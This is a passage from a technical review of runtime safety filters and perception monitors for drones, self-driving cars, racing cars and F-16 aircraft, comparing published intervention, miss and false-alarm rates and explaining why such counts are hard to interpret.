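On made-up driving scenes, the best version of FORTRESS missed 17% of the unsafe descriptions and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. With data from a walking robot in a room under construction, it missed 18% and wrongly flagged 2%. When asked directly about the robot's scenes, the reasoning model o4-mini caught every unsafe one but also flagged 30% of the safe ones. FORTRESS's performance also varied with the model it used to compare descriptions. With one such model, it missed 3% of the unsafe scenes for a boat but 41% of those for the robot, so a miss rate measured on one machine does not reliably predict the rate on another.

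### Filtering actions or correcting observations

A perception monitor checks whether the estimate is good enough to use. If engineers know roughly how wrong the estimate can be, they can instead assume the worst error at every step. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) compared two ways of doing this for small drones with unreliable satellite navigation.

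In the simulation, about 65 delivery drones fly along crossing and merging routes. Once a second, each drone's learned policy chooses to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Two drones that come within 100 m of each other count as a *near mid-air collision*. The policy was trained with accurate positions, but in the tests an adversary shifted the reported positions by up to 60 m in each direction and the speeds by up to 2 m/s, always to hide danger. A number $R$ between 0 and 1 scales these errors.

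Both methods first compute the most dangerous situation that fits the reported positions, in which the drones are closer together and approaching faster than those positions indicate. *Action filtering* then checks the policy's action against a safety condition in that situation and changes the action if it fails. *Observation filtering* gives the policy that situation as input and applies the action it outputs.

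Action filtering made no measurable difference to the number of near mid-air collisions. Its condition uses the safety margin

$$h = \|r\|^2 - 100^2 + \alpha\, r \cdot v,$$

where $r$ is the position of one drone relative to the other, $v$ is their relative velocity and $\alpha$ is a weight in seconds. The last term is negative when the drones approach each other. An action passes if $h$ after one second is at least 80% of its present value.

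A safety filter can bring two drones closer together even when their positions are known exactly. Suppose drone A is 300 m from a crossing and drone B is 500 m from it on a perpendicular route, both flying at 20 m/s. If neither changes speed, A crosses first and they pass 141 m apart. With $\alpha = 20$, the margin is 10,000 now and would be −5,200 after one second, so the filter rejects holding speed. It also rejects speeding up, and makes A slow down. This delays A, so it reaches the crossing closer to the time B does. After one such intervention the drones would pass 102 m apart, and after two, about 60 m. Speeding up once would have increased the distance to 175 m. With $\alpha = 5$, the filter would let A hold its speed for the first nine seconds.

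Zongo and Wei explain their results the same way. The condition covers one second, but the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds. A large $\alpha$ makes the filter fire on encounters that the policy would have handled, and the forced action interrupts the sequence. With $\alpha = 20$, the filtered drones did worse than unfiltered ones. When the filter was set to allow for the largest position errors, it overrode nearly every action at low levels of degradation, again without improving safety.

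Observation filtering worked much better. The table gives near mid-air collisions per simulated episode when the filter assumed errors of up to 70% of the maximum. This setting can make two drones appear up to 84 m closer together in the policy's input.

| Degradation $R$ | Unfiltered policy | Corrected observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
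| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

With perfect navigation, the correction seems to have done harm. The near-collision rate rose from 0.02 to 0.08. Each figure comes from 100 episodes, so that means eight near collisions instead of two, which could be chance. However, the rate with perfect navigation also rose when the filter assumed even larger errors, as we would expect if the policy was dodging conflicts that didn't exist. When the filter assumed errors of at most 10% of the maximum, it lost most of its benefit once $R$ reached 0.25.

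Zongo and Wei wrote the safety condition by hand, applied it to a policy that had learned without it, and could correct the policy only by choosing among three actions, so their results don't show that action filtering is bad in general. Action filtering can also come with a proof that the applied action meets the condition, while the safety of observation filtering depends entirely on how well the policy responds to the corrected input.

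Observation filtering also leaves no interventions to count, because the system always executes the policy's action unchanged. An engineer could run the policy on both the reported and the corrected positions and log each step where the two actions differ. The log would record when the possible navigation error was large enough to change the policy's action.

### How often monitors miss a wrong detection

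Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and measured both the errors the monitors missed and their false alarms. The network made an error in 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images, by a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway.

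- The *operating-conditions monitor* checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range for which engineers designed the system.
- The *image monitor* rejects images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images.
- The *network monitor* rejects a detection if values inside the network differ from those that accompany correct detections.

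The first three columns of figures are percentages of all images. The last follows from them and is the share of rejected images that the network got wrong.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Wrong among rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Network | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

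Together the monitors missed about half of the errors and needlessly rejected nearly a third of all images. If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of the rejected images would contain an error. The rate was barely higher for the operating-conditions and image monitors, so on these images an alarm from either was almost no help in telling whether the network was wrong. The network monitor's alarms were more informative, but that monitor missed four out of five errors.

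An alarm can still supply information that a plan check lacks. In the opening example, all three plan tests passed because they used the same wrong distance to the wall, and only a monitor on the camera or its network could have raised an alarm in time. Knowing which kind of monitor raised the alarm also narrows down the cause, which is useful because an aircraft outside its approach path, a fogged lens and an unusual pattern inside the network need different repairs. To learn whether the alarm mattered, an engineer would have to recompute the plan from the true state afterwards and check whether it was still safe.

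Dario and colleagues also tested the image and network monitors on deliberately degraded images. With medium defocus blur, the image monitor caught every error only by rejecting every image, including the 58% in which the network had found the runway correctly. With medium frosted-glass blur, the image monitor missed about 85% of the errors. The network monitor did worst under the strongest noise. The runway network was wrong in 82% of those images, and the monitor missed 94% of the errors.

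## Evidence from real vehicles and aircraft

Real machines have delays, gusts and model errors that most simulations leave out. But researchers can't repeat a real drive from exactly the same start with the filter switched off, as they can in simulation. Few hardware tests use a learned controller and report both how many times the filter intervened and why. Tests of a self-driving car from 2021 come closest, although its developers published the reasons only for simulated driving.

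### A learned planner in San Francisco

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to imitate 300 hours of human driving and used it to drive a car in downtown San Francisco. The network takes in the positions of nearby road users, a detailed map, the traffic lights and the route, and outputs a planned trajectory. A rule-based *fallback layer* then checks the trajectory in three ways.

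- *Physical feasibility.* Acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), curvature and steering must stay within limits that the engineers found in vehicle tests. They usually tightened some of these limits for comfort.
- *Traffic rules.* The plan must not run a red light or a stop sign, violate the right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- *Collision risk.* The car must not overlap the predicted position of another road user, and it must keep minimum gaps in distance and time.

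If a plan fails any check, the layer generates several trajectories along the lane. Some hold the car's speed, some keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, and some make an emergency stop. The layer applies the same checks to these trajectories and, of those that pass, executes the one closest to the network's plan. The layer has no terminal set, and there is no proof that a safe trajectory will always exist.

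Vitelli and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on 80 hours of recorded driving that were not in its training data. The table gives events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Network alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human had | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The collision figures include every case in which the car came within 5 cm of a road user, an obstacle or the road's edge.

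In simulation, the layer rejected plans mainly because they left the drivable surface, hit a moving road user's predicted position, left too small a gap, steered too abruptly or hit a static obstacle. Of these, only abrupt steering is a physical-feasibility failure, possibly because the network's output stage already limits acceleration, jerk, curvature and steering angle.

Vitelli and colleagues also went through the failures by hand and traced several to the network. It cut corners too closely and underestimated the size of large vehicles, and one of its plans would have hit a bus. It also sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic near traffic lights, which they attribute to artificial shifts in the car's position they added during training. Engineers can use findings like these to decide what to retrain, which they couldn't do from the rejection rate alone.

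With the layer on, every version of the network had close to zero collisions, even those trained on less than 50 hours of driving, so this collision rate doesn't show how good the network was.

The car drove more than 150 miles on public roads, and the fallback layer controlled it for about 7.9% of the driving time. Vitelli and colleagues do not break this figure down by reason, but the layer was probably not preventing collisions for most of that time. At the simulated rate, the network alone would have had about 14 collisions in 150 miles. If the car averaged 15 miles per hour, the layer was in control for about 47 minutes, or more than three minutes per expected collision. For the rest of that time, it may have been keeping gaps, obeying traffic rules and avoiding abrupt manoeuvres.

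The road test is also too short to confirm the simulated collision rate. Even at 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a 150-mile drive would have no collisions about half the time. The system dates from 2021, so its rates don't apply to current driving software.

The layer did not prevent every failure. In one simulated case, the network had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. Each earlier plan had passed the layer's checks because they did not limit how close the car could drive to the line. By the time the layer intervened, its replacement trajectory could no longer keep a comfortable distance from the other vehicle.

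### Rejected plans, human takeovers and minimal-risk stops

Human safety drivers supervised the San Francisco tests. The 7.9% figure covers only the fallback layer, and Vitelli and colleagues do not report how often the drivers took over.

After a *rejected plan*, the software replaces one trajectory with another and keeps driving. In a *human takeover*, a person takes control, either by choice or because the software prompts them to. In a *minimal-risk stop*, the automated system ends the trip early and stops the vehicle in the safest place it can reach.

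A list of *disengagements*, the moments when a test vehicle leaves automated driving, can omit a planner's mistakes and include events in which the planner made none. Suppose a planner proposes a path too close to a parked lorry, and the fallback layer rejects it and moves the trajectory half a metre to the side. The passengers may notice nothing, and the list would not include the planner's mistake. On the next street, the safety driver brakes because a cyclist is wobbling. The list would include this takeover, although the plan had passed every check and was not a mistake. Later a sensor fails and the car pulls over, which the list might also include, although the planner has again made no mistake.

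The counts of driver takeovers and fallback rejections also depend on each other. A driver who brakes early prevents rejections that would have followed a second later, and a fallback layer that acts early leaves the driver less to correct. Takeovers can therefore fall because the fallback layer became stricter or the driver more relaxed, even if the planner stayed the same.

### Chattering on a small drone

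*Chattering* is when a machine swings back and forth at the edge of what its filter allows, because the controller repeatedly steers it towards a limit and the filter pushes it back. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, measured this on a Crazyflie 2.0 drone. The main controller in these flights was a linear-quadratic regulator, not a learned controller.

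An ordinary predictive safety filter minimises only the correction it makes now. It lets the drone get very close to the limit and then has to correct sharply. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had the filter minimise its corrections over the next $M$ steps instead:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} 0.85^{\,j}\,\|\pi(x_j) - u_j\|^2.$$

Here $\pi(x_j)$ is the action that the main controller would propose at the predicted state $x_j$, and $u_j$ is the filter's own planned action. The filter finds the proposals by simulating the main controller. This works for a neural network but not for a human pilot, because a program cannot look up the pilot's future commands.

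The drone had to follow a path that swung 1.5 m to either side, while the filter had to keep it within 0.75 m of the centre and below 0.5 m/s. The path was too fast near the centre and too far out near the ends, so it always broke at least one limit. The counts therefore reflect the task as well as the filter.

The table gives averages over five flights of 497 time steps. A correction counts if it is at least 10% of the size of the applied command.

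| Filter | Steps corrected | Largest correction (m) | Rate of change of commands (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M = 1$ | 76 | 0.46 | 30.3 |
| $M = 2$ | 81 | 0.45 | 23.2 |
| $M = 5$ | 175 | 0.42 | 13.7 |
| $M = 10$ | 194 | 0.30 | 6.2 |
| $M = 1$, with a penalty on changing the command | 299 | 0.44 | 15.9 |

When the filter looked ten steps ahead, the swing near the limits fell from 16.3 to 3.6 cm, but the filter corrected about two and a half times as many steps. Choosing the filter with the lowest intervention rate would have meant choosing the one that chattered most.

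Chattering can also undermine the safety guarantee, which holds only if the model's errors stay within an assumed bound. Engineers usually estimate that bound from smoother flights, and rapid changes of command may push the errors past it. Chattering also occurred in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, even with a nearly exact model. Two of the three controllers in that simulation were learned, and the new filter reduced the rate of change of the commands by up to 73%.

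A filter can also fail by not acting. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) deals with control barrier functions in states where the command has no immediate effect on the safety condition, so the condition does not restrict the command. On a real quadrotor, a filter with a single barrier function oscillated and let the drone leave the safe set, while a filter with several kept it inside.

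### A miniature race car that learned behind its filter

In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to drive a real 1:28-scale car on a track 80 cm wide. The network received the car's motion, its position on the track and the curvature of the next 1.5 m, and output steering and motor commands. It learned through DAgger to imitate an MPC expert, so it had to drive the real car while it still drove poorly.

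The predictive safety filter ran 80 times a second and planned 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead. In the first round of training, the filter intervened repeatedly because the network's actions would have cut corners. A few rounds later, the filter made almost no major corrections.

The track and the filter stayed the same, so the drop is good evidence that the network improved. Tearle and colleagues colour the car's path by the size of each correction but give no counts. Their filter also has no separate list of reasons for its corrections, although it mainly guarded against leaving the track.

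In another test, a human driver deliberately failed to steer around corners and swerved towards the wall. The filter kept the car on the track.

Applying the theory to a real car required some compromises. The program treated the track limits and the terminal condition as soft constraints, so violations were heavily penalized but allowed, and the solver could always find a solution. The terminal set was valid only for constant curvature, but the curvature of a real track varies. Tearle and colleagues judged this adequate because the car handled the changes in practice.

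*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) demonstrates a filter that is itself learned, using a full-size test car in shared-control racing on a closed course. Nobody can compute the exact safe set for this car, so the researchers compared the filter's network with a larger one trained for longer. This comparison will not reveal mistakes that both networks make.

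### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter has the longest operational record of any backup discussed here. Its main controller is a human pilot, so the record is evidence about triggers and backups but not about learned controllers.

The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take during a recovery, as the programme's manager Amy Burns explained to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and compares it with a terrain profile from an onboard map. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the system acts as soon as the predicted path touches the profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The trigger therefore tests whether the backup would still work.

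A fixed minimum altitude would be a much cruder trigger. If an F-16 dives at 250 m/s and pulls up with a net upward acceleration of about 4 g, it flies an arc with a radius of about 1,600 m. It loses about 210 m during the pull-up from a 30-degree dive and about 800 m from a 60-degree dive. A trigger at 500 m would be needlessly early for the 30-degree dive and too late for the 60-degree dive.

Six earlier systems on the F-16 only warned the pilot, and Burns said the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite them. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and the systems often warned so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore tried to eliminate *nuisance activations*, in which the system takes control when the pilot does not need help.

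To find the right moment for the system to act, test pilots flew towards terrain and rated how anxious they felt. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports that the system acts when 1.5 seconds remain to avoid hitting the ground. Burns said that it acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, and that 1.5 seconds was the closest pilots were willing to get. Either time is measured differently in the two accounts or the design changed. In both accounts, the system acts only after a pilot would normally have pulled up.

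In May 2016 a trainee lost consciousness during a hard turn over the American Southwest. When the trainee came round and began to pull up, Auto GCAS had already started the recovery. Thuloweit counted four pilots saved by that August. In later counts, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so one count may simply be older.

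These sources report saves but not total activations, so we can't calculate how many activations were unnecessary. Identifying a save also takes judgement, since a conscious pilot might have recovered without the system. According to Edwards Air Force Base, engineers have adjusted the path predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers since 2010 to protect in more situations and reduce nuisance activations. Because these changes affect when the system activates, activation counts from different years would not be directly comparable.

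Two studies examined nuisance activations in a version of the ground collision avoidance system for small private aircraft, and got very different results. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) replayed more than 8,000 recorded flights through the software. The system would have taken control unnecessarily at least once in over 30% of them, most often near airports. It had a protection rate of 98.5% in a separate simulation of more than 60,000 flight conditions, some of them dangerous.

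LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, found few nuisance activations in 53 real flights with an experimental system that used the same NASA software. At the replay's rate, about 16 of those flights would have had a nuisance activation. The two studies may have used different settings, and test pilots may fly differently from private pilots. The replay also relied on position broadcasts, whose altitude errors caused at least one false activation.

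Crashes are so rare that even a much better trigger would produce mostly unnecessary activations. LeClair and colleagues give a baseline of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours of private and other general aviation. At that rate, we would expect about 0.03 fatal accidents of any kind in the replayed flights, which lasted a little over 3,000 hours in total. About 2,400 of those flights would have had an unnecessary activation, or roughly 80,000 such flights for every expected fatal accident. Auto GCAS could prevent only some of those accidents.

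### Learned agents in a fighter jet

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight controllers. Learned agents began flying it in late 2022 under a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and in September 2023 one fought a simulated dogfight against a crewed F-16. The agents had trained in billions of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

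The main protection was a system that predated the agents. The Air Current reports that it was first proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a *safety trip* disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things still seem to get worse at first, then slowly improve. The team left this system unchanged because the agents were unproven.

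As a further precaution, the team practised defensive manoeuvres first, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a developer's account, mentions rules for breaking off an engagement, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet.

A safety trip ends the agent's control of the aircraft, whereas a fallback layer like the one in San Francisco may hand control back moments later. A log of trips would be much shorter than a log of rejected plans, but each entry could record which limit the aircraft was approaching. None of these accounts gives the number of trips or the limits involved.

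According to DARPA, as reported by FlightGlobal, the safety pilots did not have to intervene in the dogfight trials. Since a trip hands control to a safety pilot, this suggests that no trips occurred in those trials, unless DARPA counted only takeovers that the pilots chose to make. The report does not cover the 21 test flights before the dogfights, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Even a complete count of trips in those flights would combine many versions of the system. DARPA (2023) reported some differences between the first flights and the simulations but no major problems.

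In September 2024 the same aircraft tested a filter that blends commands, as AutoSafe does, instead of disconnecting the main controller. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it with a human pilot, although they designed it for learned agents as well. For most limits, the backup is a level 180-degree turn. The filter simulates the turn and finds the smallest safety margin $h$ along the way. It then gives the backup's command the weight

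$$\lambda = e^{-\beta \max\{0,\,h\}}$$

and the pilot's command the remaining weight, $1 - \lambda$. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the backup's share grows near a limit. If $\lambda$ is 1/2 at a margin of 300 feet, it is 1/4 at 600 feet and about 1/1,000 at 3,000 feet.

In one test the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet. In another the pilot demanded far more than the permitted 4 g, and the filter capped the command. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, although the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a slight delay. Since the pilot was trying to break the limits, we could not have used the number of interventions to estimate how often a pilot or a learned agent needs the filter.

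### What operators choose to publish

Operators and researchers choose which results to release, so the published cases are not a representative sample. DARPA's programme manager declined to reveal who won the first dogfights because the outcome was classified. The F-16 programme has much more reason to publicise the pilots its system rescued than the times it interrupted a pilot who was in no danger.

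Selecting cases can also be a sensible part of an experiment. For their cart-pole simulations, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used only starting states from which the unfiltered controller broke a constraint at least five times and the ordinary filter could prevent this. These states are useful for comparing filters, but not for estimating how often the learned controllers needed one, because the researchers discarded every start from which the controllers broke a constraint fewer than five times.

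The same term may also have different definitions in different published figures. In the San Francisco planner's simulations, passing 4 cm from a parked car counted as a collision. In the Crazyflie flights, a 9% change to a command did not count as a correction. On the X-62A, a test could count as a success even if the load briefly exceeded its limit. Each definition suits its own experiment, but pooling the figures would combine different kinds of event.
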